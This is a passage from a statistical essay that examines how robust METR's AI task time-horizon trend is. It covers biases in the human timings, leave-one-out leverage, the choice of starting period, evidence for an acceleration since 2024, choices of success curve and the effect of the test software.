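The ratios vary widely, but the differences are all between about one hour and an hour and a half. This would happen if contractors first had to spend a roughly fixed amount of time learning how the project works. For example, they asked what DVC (the project's data management tool) was. Four issues are too few to establish this pattern, especially since three of them took maintainers five minutes each and one contractor earned only a quarter of the score.

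If the pattern held more widely, the choice between the two groups would affect the doubling time as well as the level. Suppose contractors always need 80 minutes more than maintainers. A model whose horizon grows from 85 minutes to 9 hours 20 minutes in contractor time has doubled its horizon 2.7 times. In maintainer time, the horizon has grown from five minutes to eight hours, or 6.6 doublings, so the same progress would appear more than twice as fast. The timed SWE-bench tasks roughly fit this pattern, since people needed much longer than the assigned time on the short tasks and only slightly longer on the long ones.

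METR's main suite should be less affected because its tasks require little knowledge of a particular project. In the experiment, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 performed about as well on the issues as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. One issue, which required simple comments in ten Python files, took maintainers less than five minutes, but the models failed all 30 attempts.

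But the models and the contractors struggled for different reasons. The models knew the tools but had difficulty with the project's wider context. Their success rates matched the contractors' times on these few issues, but that may change as models get better at using large amounts of context. For now, a two-hour horizon is best read as two hours of work for a skilled newcomer. An employee who knows the code might finish the same task much faster.

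### Who was timed, and who failed

METR's human sample could bias its task times in opposite directions. Most of the professionals in it had attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and Kwa and colleagues think they were probably much more skilled than the average software engineer, which makes the times too short for typical workers. They also knew much less about each task's setting than an employee would, which makes the times too long. Nobody has shown that these two effects are equally large or that they stay the same as tasks get longer.

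A mismatch between people and tasks could also bias the trend. METR tried to give each person suitable work, but Kwa and colleagues doubt that it always succeeded. If long tasks more often need specialised knowledge, poorly matched people will make those tasks look longer relative to short ones, and progress will look too fast. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis using only people whose abilities they were very confident in. They found their results largely robust to this change too, but again gave no separate figure.

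Counting only successful attempts creates a bias that probably goes the other way, making the recorded times for hard tasks too short. METR encouraged people to give up on tasks they might not finish in a reasonable time, so slow successes are partly missing from the data. People who fail also tend to be those who would have needed longer.

METR leaves failed attempts out of the human times because a failed attempt doesn't show how long success would have taken. Recordings also show that people sometimes gave up on tasks that seemed well within their ability, so treating every failure as evidence of difficulty would add a different error. Kwa and colleagues accept that leaving out failures may skew the human times, and say they don't know what selection effects result when people give up.

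METR later corrected human times for OSWorld by dividing them by the share of people who succeeded. The same correction gives a rough estimate of the error here. People succeeded in 95% of attempts on SWAA, and METR kept about 62% of attempts on HCAST, so the correction would lengthen the times by about 5% on SWAA and 61% on HCAST. If the error grows smoothly from five-second questions to one-hour tasks, the doubling time measured over six years falls from 196 days to about 184.

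The effect could be larger within HCAST, where people probably fail more often on day-long tasks than on ten-minute ones. Counting only successful human attempts is a good reason to distrust the level of METR's horizons. But correcting for the missing failures would most likely make the trend steeper, so their omission gives little reason to think the trend exaggerates progress.

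## Does any single model, or the chosen period, carry the trend?

METR's success curves are based on thousands of runs, but each model adds only one point to the trend line. METR counted 11 frontier models among those it tested on TH1.1, and a trend over a shorter period has even fewer points. One unusual model, or the choice of starting year, could therefore account for much of the slope.

### Removing one model at a time

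A leave-one-out fit removes one model, fits the line again and records the new doubling time. The analyst then puts the model back and removes the next one. For a straight line fitted by least squares, a formula gives the result directly:

slope with all models − slope without model i = (Dᵢ − D̄) · eᵢ / (S · (1 − Lᵢ))

As before, D is the release date and D̄ the average release date. S is the sum of (D − D̄)² over all models, and eᵢ is how far the model's log horizon lies above or below the line. Lᵢ is the model's leverage, which textbooks usually write as hᵢ:

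Lᵢ = 1/n + (Dᵢ − D̄)² / S

Here n is the number of models. Leverage depends only on the release dates and can't exceed 1. A model released at the average date can't change the slope, however far its horizon is from the line. A model released far from that date can change the slope a lot even if it lies close to the line, since it may be close only because it has pulled the line towards itself. Dividing by 1 − Lᵢ corrects for that pull.

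A line through five TH1.1 horizons from METR's January 2026 release has a doubling time of 151 days. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) lists the release dates of the first four models. Anthropic released the fifth, Claude Opus 4.5, on 24 November 2025.

| Model removed | Released | Horizon (minutes) | Position relative to the line | Leverage | Doubling time without it |
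|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 6% above | 0.94 | 120 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 31% below | 0.20 | 150 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 11% above | 0.22 | 152 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 16% above | 0.27 | 153 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 6% above | 0.37 | 153 days |

This illustration uses fewer models than METR's own fit. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its calculations, so its current horizons differ somewhat.

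Removing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model furthest from the line, changes the doubling time by only a day, while removing GPT-4, which lies almost on the line, changes it by a month. Extending the line through the other four models back to March 2023 would give GPT-4 a horizon of 1.2 minutes, about a third of METR's estimate.

Removing any one of the 2025 models leaves the doubling time between 150 and 153 days, because GPT-4 holds one end of the trend line in place and the other models can hardly change its slope. If we leave out GPT-4 and then remove one more model, the doubling time ranges from 95 to 158 days, depending on which one we remove. The 2025 models alone therefore give only a weak estimate of the pace.

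### Which models hold the six-year line

METR's long-run trend has a similar structure. Ge and colleagues list 15 frontier models from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, ten of them from 2024 or 2025. Based on these dates, GPT-2 has a leverage of 0.50, GPT-3 has a leverage of 0.30, and none of the other 13 models exceeds 0.14.

Errors in a model's horizon affect the trend more when the model has high leverage, but the long period limits their effect. If GPT-2's horizon were 2.7 times shorter, the largest correction for guessing considered earlier, the doubling time would fall from 196 days to about 183. If GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon were 2.7 times longer, the doubling time would fall from 196 days to about 191. Neither change would make much difference to a forecast, so no plausible error in a single model's horizon would overturn the six-year trend.

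The same arithmetic explains why the six-year estimate changes slowly when the pace of progress changes. The oldest models constrain the slope of the trend line, so one new model at the end has little effect on it. It would take several models well above the line to shorten the doubling time noticeably.

### Published results

AISI's leave-one-out check on its cybersecurity trend gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months, compared with 4.7 months with all models included. Horizons would grow 5.3-fold a year at the slow end of that range and 7.6-fold at the fast end. AISI concludes that the trend doesn't depend on individual models.

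That conclusion is fair, but the range is not a margin of error, because each refit drops only one model, so the refits share most of their data and tend to agree. AISI's earlier estimate of eight months, for example, lies far outside the range. The check also covers only models from before Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and AISI's post gives no doubling time that includes those two.

The same check can be done by adding a model instead of removing one. AISI estimates a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% time horizons, starting from o1-preview (September 2024). Adding Mythos Preview shortens this to 4 months. The newest model therefore speeds up the trend only slightly, even though its position at the end of the period gives it high leverage.

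Kwa and colleagues went beyond removing one model at a time. They drew models at random with replacement, fitted the trend, and repeated this 10,000 times. With 12 frontier models, each draw leaves out about four on average and counts some others more than once. They also resampled the tasks and the runs separately. From the whole analysis, they judged it unlikely that horizons on their tasks were growing much more slowly than doubling every eight months.

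Removing a model has a wider effect in an index such as Epoch AI's, where all the values depend on each other. If a newly tested model does unexpectedly well on one benchmark and badly on another, the estimated difficulty of the first falls and that of the second rises, which changes the scores of other models that took them. A prediction of an unpublished METR time horizon based on such an index can therefore change after someone tests an unrelated model. A leave-one-out check on an index should refit the whole index, not only the line through its published scores.

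### Models that hide each other's influence

Leave-one-out fits can miss a fragile result when two influential models resemble each other, a problem statisticians call masking. Suppose another company had released a model on the same day as GPT-4, with the same 3.5-minute horizon. The doubling time for the six models would be 152 days. Removing either of these two models would give 151 days, because the other would keep the fitted line nearly the same, but removing both would give 120 days. Removing any single model would change the estimate by less than three days, even though the result depended on one release date.

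With 11 models, an analyst can try every pair (55) and every group of three (165). Doing the same for tasks is much harder, because TH1.1's 228 tasks contain about 4.9 billion possible groups of five, and each group would require new success curves for every model.

Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, describe a shortcut for searches of this size. Their concern is a study whose conclusion reverses when somebody drops a tiny part of the sample, perhaps 0.1%. The search works as follows:

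1. Define the change that would matter, such as a doubling time since 2023 that rises above 196 days.
2. Give every data point a weight of 1, and calculate how fast the result changes as the weight of each point falls.
3. Rank the points by this influence, and add up the largest influences until the total is big enough to produce the change.
4. Remove those points and fit again, to see whether the change really occurs.

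The last step, the refit, matters because the second step uses an approximation. The refit also shows that removing the worst possible group of that size would change the result at least as much as removing this group did, and possibly more.

*Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023), which applies the method to genetic data, notes that the approximation can fail when many points have to be removed. This is mostly harmless, since a conclusion that survives the removal of that many points isn't fragile. High leverage is a more serious problem for trends over models. In the five-model example, the approximation predicts that removing GPT-4 will change the doubling time from 151 to 149 days, but the true answer is 120. The approximation leaves out the division by 1 − L, which multiplies the effect by 17 for GPT-4. It is therefore better suited to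 tasks and runs, which are numerous, than to models.

Five RE-Bench problems, about 2% of the suite, accounted for most of the drop in Claude Opus 4.6's horizon when METR left out the public tasks. A systematic search over tasks would be worth doing to see whether an equally small group could also change the doubling time.

### Where the trend starts

Choosing a later starting year removes several models at once, all from the same end of the line. This affects the doubling time far more than any single omission. METR reports these figures, with 95% intervals where it gives them:

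| Models released since | Doubling time, TH1 | Doubling time, TH1.1 | Yearly growth, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days, using TH1 horizons for the three oldest models | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

These rows differ by only a few models. In the list from Ge and colleagues, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are the only frontier models from before 2023, and two versions of GPT-4 are the only ones from 2023. The estimated growth in horizons is sevenfold or seventeenfold a year, depending on whether the trend includes those two versions of GPT-4.

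The intervals in the table don't settle whether the trend depends on any single model or the chosen period, because they hold the list of models fixed. They also share data, since every model in the shorter periods is in the longer ones.

No single model produces the fast pace of the trend since 2024. METR has published TH1 horizons for every frontier model from GPT-4o (May 2024) to Claude Opus 4.5 except o1-preview. A line fitted to these ten models has a doubling time of about 130 days. Leaving out one model at a time gives doubling times from 123 days (without GPT-5.1-Codex-Max) to 140 days (without GPT-4o).

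A doubling time of 130 days is noticeably longer than METR's 109. With the two GPT-4 models added, the same data give 166 days, almost exactly METR's figure for the period since 2023, so the horizons probably don't explain the difference. Stopping the series at o3 in April 2025 gives 115 days. METR may have used a different set of models for the shortest period, but it doesn't list the models for each period in its release. With about ten data points, the choice of models can easily change a doubling time by a fifth.

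The GPT-4 models matter so much because the trend appears to bend near them. We can see this by dividing the period at the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and calculating each part from its two end points, with a two-second horizon for GPT-2:

| | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 GPT-4's horizon | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Doubling time, GPT-2 to GPT-4 | 216 days | 256 days |
| Doubling time, GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 147 days | 116 days |
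| Increase in pace | about 1.5 times | about 2.2 times |

GPT-4 falls in the middle of the period, so a lower horizon for it makes growth look slower before its release and faster afterward. The change of task suite therefore greatly increased the apparent speed-up, mostly by lowering this one model's horizon, but did not change the doubling time over the full six years.

That model lies on the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, where horizons are hardest to interpret. The flat stretch doesn't fully explain the bend, though, because Nguyen and Fithian's ability estimates track METR's horizons closely and should bend in the same place.

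### Has progress sped up since 2024?

Kwa and colleagues raised the possibility that the trend had sped up when they added o3 to their data. The model lay above the long-run trend with a p-value of 0.006, meaning that if the old trend still held, a model would land that far above the line about once in 170 times. The result held when they changed the method, such as by using partial scores instead of counting each run as a success or failure.

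The p-value is less striking if any model that stood out would have been singled out in the same way. Among 12 independent models on an unchanged trend, the chance that at least one would have a p-value of 0.006 or lower is about 7%. A single model above the trend also can't show whether progress has become permanently faster. Kwa and colleagues had only seven frontier models from 2024 and 2025 and expressed low confidence in the trend for those years. They recommended a formal test for a change in slope once more models were available.

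Such a test compares a single line with one that bends. The bent line always fits at least as well because it has extra freedom, so analysts use a score that charges for each additional number the fit must estimate. One common score, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), is

BIC = n · ln(RSS/n) + k · ln n

where n is the number of models, RSS is the sum of squared distances from the line, and k is how many numbers the fit estimates. A lower score is better. A bend adds two numbers, its date and the new slope. With 15 models, it wins if it reduces RSS by more than about 30%. Under a more lenient score, the Akaike information criterion (AIC), 23% is enough.

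Several people have run comparisons of this kind:

- A LessWrong post, *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, dates a bend in METR's horizons to February or March 2024.
- Another LessWrong post, *I didn't see any METR graph extrapolations so here*, finds by AIC that lines with a break fit METR's data better than a straight line or a smooth curve.
- Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 40% acceleration in METR's horizons to October 2024, and a 90% acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index to April 2024.

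All three favour a speed-up, but they are not three independent confirmations, because the first two and Epoch's reading of METR's horizons analyse much the same data points. The standard penalties are also too mild here, because a program that tries every possible date for a bend will often find one that fits well by chance.

The disagreement over the date is unsurprising, because the list from Ge and colleagues has no frontier model between 6 November 2023 and 13 May 2024. A bend in those six months has no data point nearby, so its estimated date is where the two fitted lines cross. An error in GPT-4's horizon would shift that date.

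Explanations for the acceleration depend on when it began. Epoch AI notes that it roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* objects that o1-preview, the first reasoning model, came out months after the bend. Several models without reasoning ability already lie on the faster line. This is a good objection to the simplest version of the explanation, but it would be more decisive if anyone could date the bend to within a few months.

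### Evidence from the Epoch index

The Epoch index is a partly separate test, since it doesn't use human completion times. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. Epoch AI extended the data back to December 2021 for this comparison and warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, so the earlier, slower period is less well measured than the later one, as it is with METR's horizons.

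Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also checks whether its method produced the result. It compares eight kinds of fit, including one straight line, a line with a break selected by BIC, and separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. It repeats the comparison with four ways of turning individual releases into a record of the best score over time. One of these draws a straight line from each record to the next, so that a period with more frequent releases doesn't automatically look like faster progress. The main conclusions were the same with all four.

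A later analysis by Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. This comparison is harder to interpret because companies may have put their best efforts into reasoning models from late 2024. Non-reasoning models would then have fallen behind even if reasoning itself did not cause the faster progress.

An Effective Altruism Forum post, *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, questions whether the two measures support each other at all. It points out that benchmarks depend partly on the models people build them for, so the same measurement problem could produce an acceleration in both series. Errors in METR's human times can't be the shared cause, because they don't affect the index. But developers may have begun training harder in 2024 for the kinds of task that both measures contain.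 In that case the gains would be real on those tasks but might not extend to other work.

### A faster pace or a single jump

It is also hard to distinguish a faster trend from a one-off gain over a short period. Suppose horizons kept doubling every 196 days, but a new training method also made them four times as long at some point in 2024 or 2025. Over the 560 days from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5, horizons would double 2.9 times from the old trend and another two times from the new method. The doubling time calculated from those two models would be 115 days, close to the 112 days implied by their actual TH1 horizons.

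The two explanations lead to very different forecasts. After a one-off jump, the old pace resumes from a higher level. Kwa and colleagues think that training models to get better at taking many steps towards a goal is more likely to raise the growth rate than to provide only a single boost, but they don't rule out the latter. If the trend of 2024 and 2025 continues, their median date for models reaching a one-month horizon moves from around mid-2029 to 2027 or even late 2026.

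Later models should help to decide between the explanations. Starting from o3's TH1.1 horizon of 121 minutes, the three doubling times predict the following:

| | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 196 days | 4.4 hours | 5.7 hours |
| Doubling every 131 days | 6.5 hours | 9.6 hours |
| Doubling every 89 days | 11.4 hours | 20.1 hours |
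| METR's estimate | 5.3 hours | 12.0 hours |

An analysis ending at Opus 4.5 might have suggested that growth was returning to its old pace, but less than three months later, Opus 4.6 was above the 131-day path. The comparison is somewhat biased against the faster paths, since o3 was unusually high for its date, and METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 includes the March correction while the others don't. Still, the choice of end date clearly matters as well as the start date, and neither model is measured precisely enough to settle the question.

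The evidence favours faster growth after early 2024 than before it. The speed-up remains when one recent model is removed, and it also appears in an index that doesn't use human task times. The size of the speed-up is much less certain, with estimates ranging from a 40% increase in the growth rate to more than a doubling. Ho and colleagues also point out that their method for detecting accelerations assumes a single break, while a real acceleration might be gradual.

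### Which models get measured

A leave-one-out fit can only remove models that somebody has tested. METR warns that its list doesn't include all of the most capable models. Testing a model usually takes at least one to two weeks, and METR prioritizes tests that inform assessments of risks from autonomous AI. The May 2026 version of its web page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon.

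Missing models affect the trend only if they would have been frontier models. A missing model close to the trend line would hardly change the slope, but one far above it near the end of the period could change it considerably, as the table of leverages suggests. GPT-5.5 may be such a model, judging by its position on AISI's cybersecurity chart.

*How to game the METR plot* suggests a more systematic effect, that METR adds models only when it expects them to push the frontier. If METR skipped releases that looked disappointing, its chart could show steady progress through a period of stagnation. METR's update log doesn't fit the strong form of this claim, since it includes several models that never held the record, such as Qwen models and gpt-oss-120b. However, these models don't affect the trend, because METR fits it only to frontier models.

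A model enters the trend if its measured horizon beats all earlier ones, so models that the choice of tasks happened to favor are more likely to qualify. The more models METR tests in a period, the more the record horizon is likely to be overestimated. If five equally capable models have independent errors with a standard deviation of half a doubling, the highest measured horizon will be about 0.6 doublings too high on average, whereas a model tested alone would have no such bias.

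METR's list has about one frontier model a year up to 2022 and five or more a year in 2024 and 2025, so this effect would make progress look slightly too fast. It can't explain much of a six-year rise of around a dozen doublings. It should also be small within the period since 2024, because METR tested models at a fairly steady rate and many errors are shared between models. The effect is largest for comparisons between early and recent years, which the claim of a speed-up requires.

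The move to TH1.1 introduced another kind of selection, because METR didn't retest 19 models. Some were no longer available, and others had been far from the frontier when released and were unlikely to affect the trend. Skipping models far from the frontier is sensible when fitting a line through the record holders. But a model that fell just short of the record on TH1 might have set one on TH1.1, and models that developers have withdrawn can't be retested to find out.

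## How much depends on the fitted curve and on how runs are made and scored?

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted success curves. The 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, even though the tasks, human times and runs were the same. Earlier models' 50% horizons moved less, so the correction changed the slope of the trend as well as its height. Other choices about curves, runs and scoring can also change both. Such a choice changes the doubling time if it mostly affects the newest models, but not if it multiplies all horizons by the same factor.

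### A penalty that flattened every curve

METR means to choose the horizon h and the slope β that make the observed results as probable as possible. This amounts to maximising the log-likelihood:

L = Σ w · (S · log p + (1 − S) · log(1 − p))

The sum runs over the tasks, w is a task's weight, S is the share of runs in which the model succeeded, and p is the fitted chance of success. Until March, METR's code maximised 10 · L − β² instead. The β² term is a form of regularisation, which statisticians use to keep estimates from becoming extreme when data are scarce. It penalised steep slopes, so every curve came out slightly too flat. METR has since replaced the 10 with 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

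The penalty made the fitted slope too gentle. As in METR's comparison of domains, this made strong models' horizons too long and weak models' too short, so progress looked too fast. The penalty also made 80% horizons too short for nearly all models, with larger errors for earlier ones.

A 20% cut in a time horizon removes about a third of a doubling. Time horizons doubled nearly eight times between the first GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, so the correction lengthens the doubling time over that period by only about 4%. It matters more for trends that cover a single year.

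### Why failures on easy tasks shorten or lengthen a horizon

Even after the correction, the logistic curve also predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. A failure on a task with a fitted success rate of 99.9% lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9, ten times as much as a failure on a task with a fitted rate of 50%. A few such failures are enough to flatten the best-fitting curve, which lengthens the 50% horizon of a strong model.

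METR demonstrated this by changing all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes. Although this change only improved the results, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 to 9 hours. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to just over two hours. These figures imply that the curve's slope rose from about 0.6 to about 0.9, and that the predicted chance of Opus 4.6 failing a one-minute task fell from 2% to 0.3%.

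The same change had no substantial effect on any other model's 50% horizon. Opus 4.6's horizon is so close to the length of the suite's longest tasks that its results on tasks of a few minutes affect where the curve crosses 50%, at half a day. The three-hour difference is about 0.4 of a doubling, or 54 days of progress at 131 days per doubling, and it affects only the newest point on the trend line.

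Results on long tasks can also distort the fitted curve for shorter ones. According to *How to game the METR plot*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures on tasks of two to four hours pulled its curve down so far that, for tasks of half an hour to two hours, the curve fell below the 95% intervals for the model's actual success rates.

### Other success curves

METR tried about a dozen alternative fits on the same runs. Some keep the logistic shape but give all models the same slope, or cap the chance of success at 99.5% because people also fail trivial tasks about once in every 100 or 200 attempts. Others use a different formula, such as the Weibull curve from survival analysis, or minimise squared errors so that surprising failures count for less. The non-parametric fits assume no formula. One of them, LOESS, estimates the success rate at each task length from the nearest half of the data.

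For Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods differ by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon. Other models generally vary less. METR gives numbers for five of the fits after correcting for errors in the human times, along with the percentage change from that correction. The uncorrected horizons below follow from those two figures:

| Success curve for Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 50% horizon, corrected | 80% horizon, corrected |
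|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own slope | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 7.6 hours | 76 minutes |
| Logistic, 99.5% ceiling | 11.2 hours | 77 minutes | 7.1 hours | 85 minutes |
| Logistic, shared slope | 8.4 hours | 96 minutes | 7.9 hours | 90 minutes |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 68 minutes | 6.8 hours | 74 minutes |
| LOESS | not given | 67 minutes | no reliable value | 83 minutes |

The shared-slope curve differs noticeably from the others before the correction but not after it. Errors in human times flatten a curve fitted to a single model, but they have less effect on a slope shared by all models. Much of the disagreement between curves therefore seems to come from noisy human times for the longest tasks in the suite.

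A shared slope also removes the odd result in which better performance shortens the horizon. With the slope fixed, the best-fitting h is the one at which the curve predicts the same weighted number of successes as the model achieved, so any additional success lengthens the horizon. But the horizons are no longer fully independent, because every model's runs affect the common slope.

Two smaller choices matter much less. Dropping the family weights, or dropping the SWAA questions, changes METR's horizons by less than 10%.

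### Testing the curves on tasks they have not seen

A flexible curve can fit the existing results well by following their noise. To check for this, METR used leave-one-family-out validation. For each model, it removed each task family in turn, fitted the curve to the remaining tasks, and compared the curve's predictions for the removed tasks with the model's actual results. Removing single tasks would be too easy a test because tasks in the same family are very similar.

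The shared slope had the lowest error on both of METR's measures, squared error and log-likelihood. LOESS, Weibull and most of the logistic fits did nearly as well. METR arrived at the shared slope by pulling each model's slope more and more strongly towards the average. Predictions kept improving until all the slopes were equal. The old penalty had pulled the slopes towards zero, which has no such justification.

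If separate slopes add more noise than information, Opus 4.6's horizon was probably nearer 8 hours than 12. That would remove half a doubling and lengthen the doubling time since the first GPT-4 by about 7%, if GPT-4's horizon stayed the same. But the validation is a weak test of where the newest model's curve crosses 50%, because it averages over tasks of all lengths and contains none longer than 30 hours.

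Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with a wider set of scores. They split the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. They used four scoring rules, two of which grade the horizons directly. In these two rules, at the 50% level, the penalty for failing a task shorter than the horizon equals the penalty for succeeding on a longer one. At the 80% level, the penalty for the failure is four times as large as the penalty for the success. Combining the four rules with three ways of weighting tasks gives 12 scores.

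The shared slope did better than METR's original curve on 11 of the 12 scores. The exception was the score for 50% horizons with all tasks weighted equally, which is close to the quantity METR's chart displays. The case for the shared slope is therefore stronger for predicting success in general than for estimating the horizon on that chart.

Nguyen and Fithian then took the shared slope as their baseline and tried to improve on it with two statistical models of their own. The first replaces the logarithm of human time with a flexible rising curve, a spline, which is the same for all AI models. METR had tried splines without success, probably because it fitted a separate one to each model. The second is an item-response model, which also estimates how hard each task is:

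task difficulty = f(log human time) + family effect + task effect

Here f is the spline. The family effect lets all the crossword tasks be harder than their length suggests, and the task effect does the same for a single task. This replaces METR's 1/√n weights with an estimate of how alike the tasks in a family are. The fit also accounts for repeated runs mostly agreeing.

Both beat the baseline on all 12 scores. Most of the improvement comes from the models on the flat stretch in task difficulty. For most individual models, the difference is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so the evidence comes from the pooled result.

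Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. Their fits mostly change the estimated horizons of GPT-4-era models. These horizons have little effect on the doubling time estimated over six years, but they have more effect on a trend that starts in 2023.

### What a good fit does not explain

Some analysts have looked for a mechanism that would favour one curve over the others. If a model had the same chance of going wrong in every minute of a task's human time, its success rate would fall exponentially with task length. A Weibull curve allows that risk to rise or fall:

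p = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

Here s sets the time scale, and κ below 1 appears to mean that the risk falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models, and Ord concluded that the risk does fall.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the conclusion doesn't follow, because the average curve can flatten even when no single task gets safer as it proceeds. This happens if every task has a constant risk but some tasks are riskier than others. The model fails many of the risky tasks when they are short and nearly all of them when they are long. Its successes on long tasks therefore come mostly from safe tasks, where extra length does little harm. Zhao simulated such data, with constant risk within each task, and got a κ of 0.53.

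Repeated runs of the same task provide some of the missing information, because they show how much tasks of equal length differ. For five frontier models in the TH1 data, Zhao's estimates are evidence against a falling risk, under assumptions that he says can't be verified from the data. In TH1.1, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. So analysts can't yet choose a curve based on how models fail, and the best way to choose one is still by how well it predicts results on unseen tasks.

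### Trends at 50% and 80% success

Kwa and colleagues report that over six years, time horizons doubled every 207 days at a 50% success rate and every 204 days at 80%. In AISI's November 2025 cybersecurity estimate, the doubling time was eight months at both success rates.

The agreement is less independent than it looks, because METR reads both horizons off the same curve:

80% horizon = h · (1/4)^(1/β)

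If all models had the same slope, the 80% horizon would always be the same fraction of the 50% horizon, and the two doubling times would be identical. The close match between the doubling times therefore shows that slopes have not changed much with release date, but it adds little other evidence about reliability.

Opus 4.6 departs from the pattern, with a 50% horizon about ten times its 80% horizon, compared with four times for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew about twelvefold and the 80% horizon less than fivefold. This comparison is rough because METR calculated the two models' 80% horizons with different versions of its suite and code. The gap may mean that models' ability to complete long tasks some of the time has grown faster than their ability to complete them reliably. It may also come from the few failures on easy tasks that flatten Opus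 4.6's curve. The success of the shared slope in validation favours this second explanation.

At higher success rates, the estimate depends mostly on the choice of curve. Extending the two fits for Opus 4.6 gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds with its failures on short tasks included and nearly four minutes without them. METR declines to report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a single broken task could change the result. It expects the trend in 99% horizons to resemble the trends at other success rates.

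Another way to demand reliability is to require several successes in a row. Merlet Echavarría, whose results Zhao cites, calculated the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time. Averaged over models, this horizon was 2.33 times shorter than the usual one in TH1 and 2.39 times shorter in TH1.1. If every task of a given length had the same chance of success, a slope of 1 would make it more than five times shorter. The actual reduction is smaller, again because runs of the same task often agree. This factor would affect the trend only if it changed over time, which an average over models can't show.

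### Growth curves that agree about the past

Researchers also have to choose the shape of the trend they fit to the horizons. For models up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential trend fitted much better than a linear one or a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity at a finite date. It didn't adopt an S-shaped curve because growth had shown no sign of slowing. The early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling.

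Milder departures from the exponential are much harder to rule out. In a 2026 reanalysis, Jonas Moss estimated task difficulty, model ability and growth over time in one fit. He tried four shapes for growth in ability, which were a straight line (equivalent to exponential growth in horizons), two curves that speed up, and one that levels off. All four fit the TH1.1 results about equally well, but their forecasts differed widely, and the curve that levels off almost never reached a one-month horizon.

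Kwa objected that METR has data back to 2019, which the alternatives would probably fit badly. Moss added the older results and found that the four curve shapes still fit about equally well, although a single smooth curve fit the 2024 bend poorly. Moss's argument doesn't change the measured doubling time, but it means that the assumption about future growth must be based on something other than these data.

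Moss also argued that METR's 80% horizons are roughly ten times too long. METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes. Moss's estimate was 21 minutes for a task of average difficulty for its length, but 0.8 minutes for a randomly chosen task, because unusually hard tasks lower the average success rate by more than easy ones raise it.

A statistician who works with METR agreed with Moss that a randomly chosen task is the right standard, but his own Bayesian fit gave recent models 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss had counted errors in estimated human times as real differences in difficulty, which would exaggerate the spread. METR's ordinary curve also includes every task at each length, including hard ones, so it already comes close to Moss's standard. METR's alternative curves mostly lengthen the 80% horizon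 too, so a tenfold reduction looks unlikely. In Moss's own results, the two definitions differ in level but have the same slope, so even a tenfold reduction would not change the doubling time.

### Two test systems, same tasks

METR ran its original tests in Vivaria, test software it built in 2023, and moved to Inspect, an open-source system from AISI, with TH1.1. To separate the software from the new tasks, METR ran five models on the TH1 tasks in both:

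| Model | Vivaria | Inspect | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes | +5% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes | −7% |

GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in Vivaria when METR compared success rates task by task. METR thinks these two models were somewhat sensitive to the agent software, including its prompts. The other differences could be due to chance.

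The changes in horizon don't follow release date closely, but with only five models, even small changes can shift the fitted trend. The doubling time across all five is 122 days with the Vivaria horizons and 105 days with the Inspect ones. Without GPT-4o, which was released well before the other four, the figures are 144 and 131 days. Switching software can therefore change the doubling time over a short period by about 9 to 14%, even if most models' horizons change only slightly.

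On the TH1.1 tasks, the effect nearly disappeared. GPT-4o's horizon was 6 minutes in Vivaria and 5 in Inspect, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 56 and 57, and o3's was 116 and 119. The switch probably explains little of the faster trend in TH1.1, though three models are too few to rule out a modest contribution.

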